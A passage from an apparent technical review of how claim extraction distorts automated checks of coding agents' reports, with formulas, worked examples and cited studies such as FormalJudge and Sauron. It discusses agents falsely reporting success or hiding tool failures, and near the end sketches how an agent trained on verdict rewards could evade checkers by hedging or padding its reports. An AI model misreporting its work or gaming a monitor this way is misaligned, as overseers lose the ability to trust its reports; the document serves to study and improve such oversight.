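| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Coding agents' plans | 50 passages, 171 items | At least one in 18% of passages | 19% |
| Yang and colleagues | Coding agents' reports | 409 reports, 2,356 claims | At most 13% of unfaithful claims | Not measured |

Averaging these rates would make little sense because they measure different things. A program that finds 99% of cited facts may still miss most of the uncited ones, and a passage with one missed intention may contain several others that the extractor found. None of the studies gives a separate rate for distorted claims, although agents' reports contain many versions, conditions and hedges that an extractor can lose.

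Yang and colleagues' annotations would be a good starting point for measuring all three errors on coding reports. A team could run an ordinary extractor on the 409 reports, match its output to the 2,356 annotated claims, and have people compare every unmatched claim with the original report. The team would also need to read a sample of the reports from scratch to find claims missing from both lists.

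## How extraction errors change the verdict on a report

A report-checking system often gives its result as the share of claims it found unsupported. Users will read this as a measure of the agent's accuracy, but it also depends on which claims the extractor dropped and which it invented.

### From error rates to the unsupported share

Suppose a report contains *T* true claims and *F* false ones, where "true" means that the evidence supports the claim. The extractor keeps a share *rT* of the true claims and a share *rF* of the false ones. It also adds *H* invented claims, and the checker judges a share *u* of those unsupported. If the checker makes no mistakes, the result is:

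observed share = (F × rF + H × u) ÷ (T × rT + F × rF + H)

If a long report makes 30 true claims and 10 false ones, 25% of its claims are false. An extractor might keep 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, and invent four claims that the evidence doesn't support.

| | In the report | On the extractor's list | Judged unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claims | 30 | 27 | 0 |
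| False claims | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Invented claims | None | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 37 | 10 |

The invented claims move the observed share much closer to the truth, from 6 out of 33 (18%) to 10 out of 37 (27%). If the extractor had invented three claims instead of four, the share would be exactly 25%. But four of the agent's ten false claims never reached the checker, and four of the ten "unsupported" verdicts are about things the agent didn't write.

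Extraction errors can cancel out across a group of reports and still make the verdict on every report wrong. Suppose one agent writes ten true claims, and the extractor keeps them all and invents an eleventh, which the checker rejects. Another agent writes nine true claims and a false one, and the extractor drops the false one. The checker has rejected one of the 20 extracted claims, which matches the one false claim among the 20 the agents wrote, but the system has failed the report with no false claims and passed the report that had one.

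In the formula, a distorted claim can count as one dropped claim and one invented claim. For the honest login-bug report, the list has two faithful claims and three the agent never made, so the observed share is 3 ÷ (2 + 3), or 60%.

Some systems flag a whole report if any claim fails. If 5% of an extractor's claims are invented, and the errors are independent, such a system will flag about 26% of honest reports with six extracted claims. It will miss 40% of reports whose only false claim has a 60% chance of being extracted.

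*VetScore* includes a small test of how extraction faults affect a score. The researchers checked 120 segments by hand, wrote corrected lists of claims for the 11 that had faults, and ran the rest of the system again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average absolute change in score was 0.07 for those 11 segments. It was only 0.006 across all 120, because the other 109 had nothing to correct. The sample had no dropped or invented claims, so the test covers only milder faults.

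### When the extractor drops false claims

If the extractor invents nothing, the formula becomes simpler when written as odds, the number of unsupported claims for each supported one:

observed odds = true odds × (rF ÷ rT)

For a given report, the measured share of false claims depends only on the ratio of the two recall rates. An extractor that misses half of the agent's false claims still gives the right share, 5 out of 20 in the example, if it also misses half of the true ones.

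Overall recall is a poor guide to either problem. In the worked case, the extractor kept 33 of the 40 claims, a recall of 82.5%. The observed share of false claims would have been 3 out of 33, or 9%, if all seven dropped claims had been false, and 10 out of 33, or 30%, if all seven had been true. When false claims are rare, an extractor can drop them all and still have high recall.

Weighting claims by importance can make one omission matter more. *VetScore* rates the harm a claim could do from 1 to 5, and its formula gives a claim rated 5 about 50 times the weight of a claim rated 1. Suppose a passage has four claims, rated 5, 3, 2 and 1, and only the claim rated 5 is unsupported. The passage scores about 0.3. If the extractor drops that claim, the score rises to a perfect 1.

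Extractors may drop false claims more often than true ones. An agent that hasn't checked its work may write "everything should be in good shape now", and extractors designed to skip predictions or ambiguous sentences will tend to skip this one. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) shows VeriScore's method skipping a prediction in a chatbot's answer about a Russian fighter jet. The method extracted the statements about delays, budgets, engines and stealth, but nothing from the closing sentence, which said that the jet's success would depend on various factors.

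The bias could also go the other way and make an agent look less accurate than it was. Many false claims in agents' reports are bold and specific, like "All tests pass", while careful agents hedge statements that turn out to be true. If an extractor kept 60% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, the observed share of false claims in the example would be 9 out of 27, or 33%.

None of the extraction tests described earlier gives recall separately for true and false claims. Yang and colleagues' results imply that their detector dropped at most 13% of unfaithful claims, but there is no matching figure for faithful claims, so the ratio between the two rates is unknown. Running an extractor on the reports they annotated would give both rates.

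### Claims the extractor corrects

An extractor can also hide a false statement by replacing it with a true one. Huang gives a hypothetical example in which a text has the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor put the right date in its claim, the checker would confirm the claim, and the text would get credit for a date it got wrong.

In the formula, a silent correction counts as a dropped false claim plus an invented claim that passes. Suppose the extractor in the worked case had silently corrected two of the four false claims it dropped. The list would have 39 claims, and the checker would reject ten of them, or 26%. The observed share would be even closer to 25%, but two claims on the list would contradict the report.

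Hu and colleagues give an example in which the extractor reversed the original statement. The text stated that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The extractor returned four claims, each denying that one of the men founded one of the institutions. All four are true, so an accurate checker would give a perfect score to a text that is completely false.

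### Comparing verdicts with and without extraction

Hu and colleagues tested whether fact-checking improves when a checker judges the claims extracted from a text instead of the whole text. They used 382 claims from Wikipedia, 400 political claims, 184 ChatGPT answers and 396 Bing Chat answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, extracted the claims using the prompts from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE. Up to three checkers judged each set: AlignScore and MiniCheck, both trained for fact-checking, and GPT-4o-mini itself.

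The table shows some of the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts that pass and the share of unsupported texts that fail. Guessing would score 50%.

| Texts | Checker | Whole text | VeriScore claims | WiCE claims | FActScore claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
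| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
| Bing Chat answers | MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Bing Chat answers | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |

No extraction method helped every checker. On the Wikipedia claims, FActScore's method slightly improved the weak checker but lowered the strong one's score by nearly nine points.

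The averages also hide very large changes in individual verdicts. On the Bing Chat answers, GPT-4o-mini passed 84% of the supported answers when it read them whole and 17% when it checked the claims FActScore extracted from them. The published percentages imply that the total number of answers it passed, rightly or wrongly, fell from 314 to 68. When MiniCheck was the checker, the same extraction method raised the total from 83 to 342. Balanced accuracy changed by five points or less in both cases because the checker made a different kind of mistake after extraction.

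The rule for combining the claims' scores probably explains part of this. Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean and passed the text if it was above 0.5. FActScore's method produced about 58 claims per Bing Chat answer. If one of those 58 is invented and scores 0.01 while the other 57 score 1, the harmonic mean is 58 ÷ (57 + 100), or 0.37, and an otherwise accurate answer fails.

But bad extraction wasn't the only cause, since each extra claim also needs its own search for evidence, which can go wrong. Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off like this:

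accuracy with extraction = accuracy on short claims × (1 − extraction error) × (1 − combined search error)

accuracy without extraction = accuracy on the whole text × (1 − search error)

Suppose a single search fails 5% of the time, extraction fails 8% of the time, and the searches for all the claims have a combined failure rate of 10%. If a strong checker's accuracy rises from 80% on whole texts to 90% on short claims, its overall accuracy after counting these failures falls slightly, from 76% to 75%. If a weak checker's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its overall accuracy rises from 57% to 66%. These numbers are made up, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

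Another of their experiments shows that forcing a model to produce more claims than a text contains can make the checker less accurate. They told GPT-4o to split texts into an exact number of claims. On texts with only one claim, the checker's F1 was 0.94 when the text was left whole and 0.85 when GPT-4o had to split it into nine claims. Some splitting usually helped with longer texts. Agents' reports often contain both kinds of text, such as "Done." next to a dense paragraph about a migration.

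### Later evidence

*MiniCheck* (2024) found little benefit from extraction. Splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, and it made checking two to four times as expensive.

More recent studies with different designs also find that the choice of extractor affects the verdict. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, kept MiniCheck as the checker and changed the extractor. Across six test sets, the average macro-F1 was 65.5% with FActScore's prompt, 69.8% with VeriScore's and 71.8% with an extractor they trained. They rewarded it partly for helping MiniCheck reach the right verdict, so its lead may be smaller with another checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers perform best on claims larger than FActScore's.

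Even an extraction prompt that asks for complete claims can make verdicts less accurate. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a prompt that required every name, number and qualifier to appear in some extracted claim lowered accuracy by up to 7.4 points compared with having a model judge the original claim directly. A rigid scheme based on who, what, when, where, why and how lowered it by up to 27.6 points.

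Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suggest that evidence matters as much as the list of extracted claims. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims and reviewed the claims by hand, which should have removed many extraction errors. When people had labelled each claim and matched it with its own evidence, a model's macro-F1 on the full rumours rose from 0.56 to 0.63. With the same labels but all of the rumour's evidence repeated for every claim, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. On another collection, without labels or matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. A drop in accuracy after extraction therefore doesn't prove that the extractor misread the text.

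Extracting a text's claims is also a poor way to notice what the text leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked models to label answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference text. On questions where the incomplete answers gave only half of the reference's content, judges that listed the answer's claims were 7 to 15.5 points less accurate than judges that used a general rubric. Judges that listed the reference's claims and looked for each one in the answer did best. On common misconceptions, where the error was in the answer itself, judges that listed the answer's claims did at least as well as those that used the rubric.

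The incomplete answers were artificial, and the ranking for these questions reversed on a small set that Zhang labelled by hand under a looser standard. Still, the result suggests that a checker looking for files an agent failed to review should start from the user's request instead of the claims in the report.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far, the formula has assumed a perfect checker. If people have measured how often the judge makes mistakes, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, can correct the total:

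corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. Suppose these are 80% and 90%. In the worked case, the extractor's list has 10 unsupported claims and 27 supported ones. On average, the judge flags 8 of the first group and 2.7 of the second, so the observed share is 10.7 out of 37, or 28.9%. The correction is:

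(0.289 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.189 ÷ 0.70 = 27%

This is the correct share for the extractor's list, but the share for the report was 25%. The formula corrects for the judge's errors but not the extractor's. To correct for both, a team would first have to compare the list with the report and remove the four invented claims, leaving 6 unsupported claims and 27 supported ones. Dividing each number by the extractor's recall rate for that type of claim gives 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 and 27 ÷ 0.9 = 30, which restores the 25%. But this step needs separate recall rates for true and false claims, which the published tests don't give.

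The Rogan–Gladen correction is small when the judge is accurate. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* caught 97% of the requirements that agents had failed to meet, and 94% of the requirements it flagged were in fact unmet. About 30% of all requirements were unmet, which implies a specificity of about 97%. If a judge this accurate flagged 27% of the claims on a list, the corrected figure would be about 26%.

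The formula is unreliable when the judge is weak. In Akhter and colleagues' test, Qwen3-14B labelled 24% of the small claims false but caught only 31% of those that really were false, so it must have wrongly labelled roughly 23% of the true claims false. The denominator is then about 0.31 − 0.23 = 0.08, so a change of one percentage point in the observed share moves the corrected share by more than 12 points. An observed share of 30% becomes about 88%, and 32% becomes an impossible 113%. Any sampling error in the observed share grows by the same factor.

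Another model in that test did even worse. It labelled 5.4% of all the claims false but only 3.9% of the ones that were false, so its "false" labels were less reliable than random ones. This makes the formula's denominator negative, so its estimate of the number of false claims would fall as the model labelled more claims false.

The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the new claims as on the claims used to test it. A judge tested only on clear, complete sentences may do worse on a list full of unresolved pronouns. Even a perfect correction applies only to the total and can't identify which agent the judge wrongly flagged.

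### Verdicts as training rewards

Developers can use verdicts to train agents as well as to evaluate them, rewarding an agent when its work passes. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* warns that a judge that believes an agent's own account may reward convincing but false reports of success, and that agents can learn to exploit such a judge. Agents could exploit the extractor in a similar way. Magomere and colleagues' extractor, for example, returns "No Verifiable Claim" for a sentence with nothing to check, and it can also give up on a sentence it can't make self-contained. If the reward depends only on the extracted claims, an agent could avoid a penalty by replacing "The backup is complete" with the vaguer "The backup should be in good shape".

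This is an inference from how the extractors work, since Magomere and colleagues trained the extractor, not the agent that writes the text. Padding the report would also raise the reward. If the agent in the worked case added 20 trivial true claims and the extractor kept 18 of them, the unsupported share would fall from 27% to 18%, although every false claim would still be in the report.

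## Reducing extraction errors and what each remedy costs

A statistical correction can correct the total across many reports, but not the list of claims extracted from any one report. To correct the list, a team has to change how it extracts claims. Most remedies reduce one kind of error but add some of another, and researchers have tested most of them on texts other than agents' reports.

### Copying and quoting the report

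The simplest defence against invented claims is to have the model copy the text. HallDetect, the system described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, prompts the model to extract each claim exactly as it appears in the answer, even if the claim looks wrong. A model that copies exactly can't add "NASA's" to a mention of a rover or change 14 passing tests to 13.

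But the same prompt also requires standalone sentences, and a copied sentence often can't stand alone. If "I could not run it there" is copied exactly, a checker can't tell what "it" or "there" refers to. According to the paper, the system's main bottleneck is pronouns separated from what they refer to, because they lead the checker to find contradictions that don't exist. Copying only part of a sentence can also remove a limit on the claim. "The migration script should work" appears word for word in the login-bug report, but the full sentence includes "on staging".

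HallDetect's settings can also drop or alter claims. The prompt asks for at most ten claims per answer, so a report with 40 would lose most of them. The model stops writing at the first blank line, which would cut off a list with gaps between its groups. A clean-up step strips digits from the start of each line to remove list numbering, so a claim like "7 locations updated" could lose its 7. All of this is easy to change. The paper doesn't compare its prompt with an ordinary one, so it's hard to know how much copying helps. The F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.77 on news summaries measure how well the whole system flags unfaithful summaries.

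A model may also fail to copy text exactly. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the description of the crime from Slovak criminal verdicts. They compared 100 outputs with the verdicts, and only 26 matched exactly. Another 71 were 95% to 99% similar, and one fell below 90%. High similarity doesn't rule out a change in meaning, because the outputs averaged about 1,250 characters, and deleting "not" from a text that long leaves it more than 99% similar.

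The researchers therefore added a program that finds the passage in the verdict that most closely matches each output and stores that passage instead. The stored text is always a real quotation, and the lack of a close match signals that an output may be invented. The matching needs no further model call, and the extraction itself cost about 49 cents per 1,000 verdicts.

Separate claims are harder to match than one long passage, because a good extractor rewords them. The table applies a common similarity measure to three claims from the login-bug example:

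similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

| Extracted claim | Closest text in the report | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent fixed the login bug (faithful) | I fixed the login bug | 69% |
| The migration script works on staging (distorted) | The migration script should work on staging | 81% |
| All tests pass (distorted) | All 14 tests in the auth module pass | 39% |

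A cut-off at 80% would accept the claim that lost its hedge and reject the faithful one. Rejecting "All tests pass" would leave nothing on the list about the auth tests, so a distorted claim would become a dropped one. For agents' reports, it seems better to have the extractor return a short quotation with each claim and have a program check that the quotation is in the report. The claim can then use clearer wording than the quotation. A model can still attach a real quotation to an invented claim, so something also has to compare the two.

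### Looking again for dropped claims

Giving the extractor less text at a time can reduce omissions. In Han and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 missed about half as many claims with batches of 10 sentences as with batches of 20. The smaller batches doubled the number of model calls, each of which included the full report. They also produced roughly 86 more claims to check, but covered only 26 more of the claims people had listed. Most final reports from coding agents already fit in one small batch, so this remedy matters mainly for research reports.

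A second pass over text that no claim covers is more selective. In the Claimify comparison, VeriScore skipped about 3,350 sentences, about 1,200 of which contained a claim. If a second pass recovered two-thirds of those 1,200 but also produced a claim from one in twenty of the rest, it would gain 800 sentences, raising sentence recall from 68% to about 89%, and add about 110 useless claims. Claimify would gain much less because it skipped far fewer sentences that contained a claim.

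Those success rates are assumptions. A second pass with the same prompt would probably miss many of the same claims, especially if the prompt excludes predictions or personal experience. A prompt that requires at least one claim would bring back the forced claims seen with FActScore and DnD. The second prompt should therefore drop the exclusions that don't suit agents' reports but still allow an empty answer.

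Merging the output of several extractors can also recover claims, if the extractors miss different ones. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, and two extractors each find 88 of them and invent two. The merged list has about 99 of the real claims if their omissions are independent, but only 88 if both miss the same 12. In either case it probably has four invented claims, because two models are less likely to invent the same claim than to find the same real one. The list also contains many duplicates, which someone has to remove or check twice. Keeping only the claims that both extractors found would remove most of the invented ones, but would leave only about 77 real claims if omissions are independent.

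Merging lists helped Yue and colleagues, although they combined a program's claims with graduate students' claims. About 12% of the pooled claims came only from the students.

### Training the extractor for better claims

Magomere and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract claims that are both well formed and useful to a checker. The model first learned from about 13,700 examples written by a much larger Llama model. In the next stage it wrote eight lists for each input, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely. The score was:

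reward = format score + verdict score + checklist score

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The format score rewards output that a program can read. For the checklist, another model first checks that each claim is a complete sentence making one verifiable statement. A claim that fails gets zero. Otherwise the judge considers whether a reader could find evidence using the claim alone (40% of the score), whether its references are explicit (30%), whether it keeps necessary qualifiers (15%), and whether it avoids adding information (15%). The verdict score depends on what a checker makes of the list:

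verdict score = 1 − (p − label)²

Here *p* is the geometric mean of the checker's probabilities that each claim is supported, and the label is 1 for a true text and 0 for a false one.

The checklist covers invented claims and lost hedges, but no item penalizes a dropped claim. Dropping one can even raise the verdict score. Suppose a true sentence yields three claims, and the checker gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. The verdict score is 0.92 with all three claims and almost 1 without the third.

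An invented claim can increase the reward when the sentence is false. If the checker wrongly gives the sentence's two claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the verdict score is 0.46. Adding an invented claim with a probability of 0.02 raises the score to 0.95. The checklist would subtract only about 0.05 if the invention failed just one item. These examples show what the reward encourages, but the trained model may not behave this way.

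One experiment in the paper suggests that the verdict score needs something to balance it. When the researchers trained the model on only the format and verdict scores, the average number of claims per answer fell from 5.05 to 3.40 on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers unlike the training data, and macro-F1 fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. The researchers interpret this as a move to broader claims, although the count alone doesn't show whether claims were merged or dropped. The full method returned 5.22 claims per answer and scored 67.2%, slightly below the untrained model with the same prompt. On data similar to the training set, the full method raised macro-F1 from 67.5% to 73.2%.

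The trained extractor also had a higher macro-F1 than the untrained one on five of six test sets when used with a checker it hadn't trained against. On the sixth, Bing Chat's long answers, it scored 18.7% and the untrained model scored 24.9%.

Three of the researchers rated claims from 25 answers (429 sentences) without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether each claim was verifiable, faithful and clear, and whether each sentence's claims were complete and free of repetition. The paper gives the results only as a chart. It describes the trained model as about equal to FActScore and VeriScore on completeness, and better than the prompted 405-billion-parameter Llama on most criteria. FActScore's lists of claims almost always contained repetition.

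The three raters agreed least on faithfulness and completeness, the two criteria closest to the errors measured here. All three gave the same answer in 74% of cases for faithfulness and 81% for completeness, with a kappa of about 0.5 for both. Their guidelines also allow some loss of detail. For example, "The Fed raised interest rates in March" counts as a faithful version of a sentence that gives the size of the increase.

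Some errors remain. In the paper's error analysis, the extractor sometimes left a statement with several parts as one claim, and the checker accepted the claim when the evidence supported only part of it. In an example that the researchers present as correct, the model discards a remark that little else is known about a woman's current whereabouts. An extractor that discards such remarks might also discard "I could not run it there" from an agent's report.

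Training took about 128 GPU-hours, not counting the calls to the larger models. The trained extractor needs only one call per sentence, so running it takes little compute. Labelled data may cost more than the computing, since the second stage used 2,300 pieces of text with true-or-false labels and a team would need similar labels for agents' reports.

### Asking fixed questions instead

A checking system can avoid open-ended extraction by deciding in advance what to look for. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, use 15 yes-or-no questions to detect agents that hide a failure. A model answers each question separately, with only the relevant part of the agent's record in view. A logic program then combines the answers. One of its five rules is:

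deceptive = a tool failed AND the agent gave a substantive answer AND it disclosed no problem

A fixed list of questions ensures that the model considers every item on it, though the model may still answer wrongly. One question is whether the agent disclosed any problem in its final message, so the system always looks for the kind of admission that extractors tend to drop. But none of the 15 questions covers tests or a database schema, so a false claim about either could pass unnoticed.

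A single answer to the disclosure question can also leave a false claim unflagged. If the agent in the login-bug example had seen its test command crash and reported 14 passing tests anyway, its admission about staging would still make the answer "yes", and the rule above wouldn't flag the report. Another rule checks for fabrication after an admission, but it wouldn't apply because the false claim comes first.

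With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, FormalJudge correctly classified 90% to 97% of runs as honest or deceptive, depending on the agent. The same model scored 61% to 71% when asked for a verdict directly, and 70% to 80% when it could check the run with Python code. These figures measure verdicts on agents' conduct, not extraction errors. The labels came from the design of the tasks. A run with broken tools was labelled deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure, which is nearly the same as FormalJudge's rule. The prompt asking for a direct verdict didn't include that definition, so part of FormalJudge's gain may come from knowing it. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the language models that choose what to check and read the record.

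Sauron, the verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, starts from a rubric, a list of requirements for the particular task. For each requirement, a model searches the agent's record and proposes pieces of evidence, each with its exact location. A separate step retrieves the text at that location, or rejects the evidence if the location doesn't exist. It then compares exact values mechanically and sends anything that needs interpretation to a model that is given only the proposed evidence and the cited text. Kim and colleagues' tool also links claims to records, but for a person to review, and they tested it on only two cases.

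On 2,586 human-labelled requirements, Sauron's F1 for finding unmet ones was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best competing verifiers. These scores also measure verdicts. In a separate experiment, removing the evidence check lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by 40%. The full run cost about $3 per task, excluding the cost of writing the requirements, which averaged 26 per task.

Sauron and the annotators still disagreed on 65 requirements, and all but three of these disagreements were over how to read the requirement. In 48 of them, Sauron read it more strictly. If its search budget runs out, Sauron marks any undecided requirement as unmet, which could make an agent look worse than it was.

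A rubric also reveals little about an agent's honesty unless it includes a criterion for it. If the rubric requires the migration script to run on staging, an agent that admits it couldn't run the script fails, as does one that falsely claims it did. An open list of claims would distinguish the two. A team could combine the approaches by extracting claims freely and then asking a few fixed questions about the report, such as whether it says that anything was left undone. A "yes" with no matching claim on the list would show that the extraction missed something.

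### A procedure for the login-bug report

The following procedure is a proposal that combines quotation, a second pass and a check for lost hedges. The agent wrote:

> I fixed the login bug and updated the tests. All 14 tests in the auth module pass. I did not change the database schema. The migration script should work on staging, but I could not run it there.

1. **Match each claim to a quotation.** The extractor returns the shortest passage that supports each claim, or several passages if the claim needs them. A program confirms that the words are in the report, and a judge rejects any claim whose quotation is about something else.
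2. **Look at what is left.** The program marks the quoted text and sends the rest to the extractor again, with the whole report for context. The extractor may answer that there is nothing to add.
3. **Compare qualifiers.** A program lists hedges, negations, numbers and limiting phrases that are in the quotation but missing from the claim. If the change matters, the extractor rewrites the claim using the quotation's words.

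| Error in the original list | Step that catches it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented: The agent ran the full test suite | 1 | No passage supports it, so the claim is removed |
| Dropped: The agent did not change the database schema | 2 | The sentence is unmarked, and the extractor adds the claim |
| Dropped: The agent could not run the script on staging | 2 | The clause is unmarked, and the extractor adds "The agent could not run [the migration script on staging]" |
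| Distorted: All tests pass | 3 | "14" and "in the auth module" are missing and go back in |
| Distorted: The migration script works on staging | 3 | "Should" is missing and goes back in |

If every step worked, the final list would match all six reference claims. The second pass would cover only 14 of the report's 38 words, so the extra extraction would take little compute. The judge in the first step adds one call per claim, or a single call if it checks the whole list at once.

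Each step can fail. If the extractor quotes the whole last sentence to support the staging claim, the admission gets marked as covered and is left out of the second pass. Splitting sentences at words like "but" before marking them would help. The judge in the first step might accept the auth-test sentence as support for the claim about the full test suite. The qualifier check would then flag the missing "14" and "in the auth module", but it might turn the invented claim into a duplicate of the auth-test claim instead of removing it.

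A word list also produces false alarms. It would flag a claim that drops "should" from "I should mention that all tests pass", even though the omission is harmless. It will also miss hedges that aren't on the list, such as "looks fixed to me". People should add these as they find them by comparing samples of extracted claims with the reports, and a person should decide doubtful cases whenever the verdict could count against the agent.
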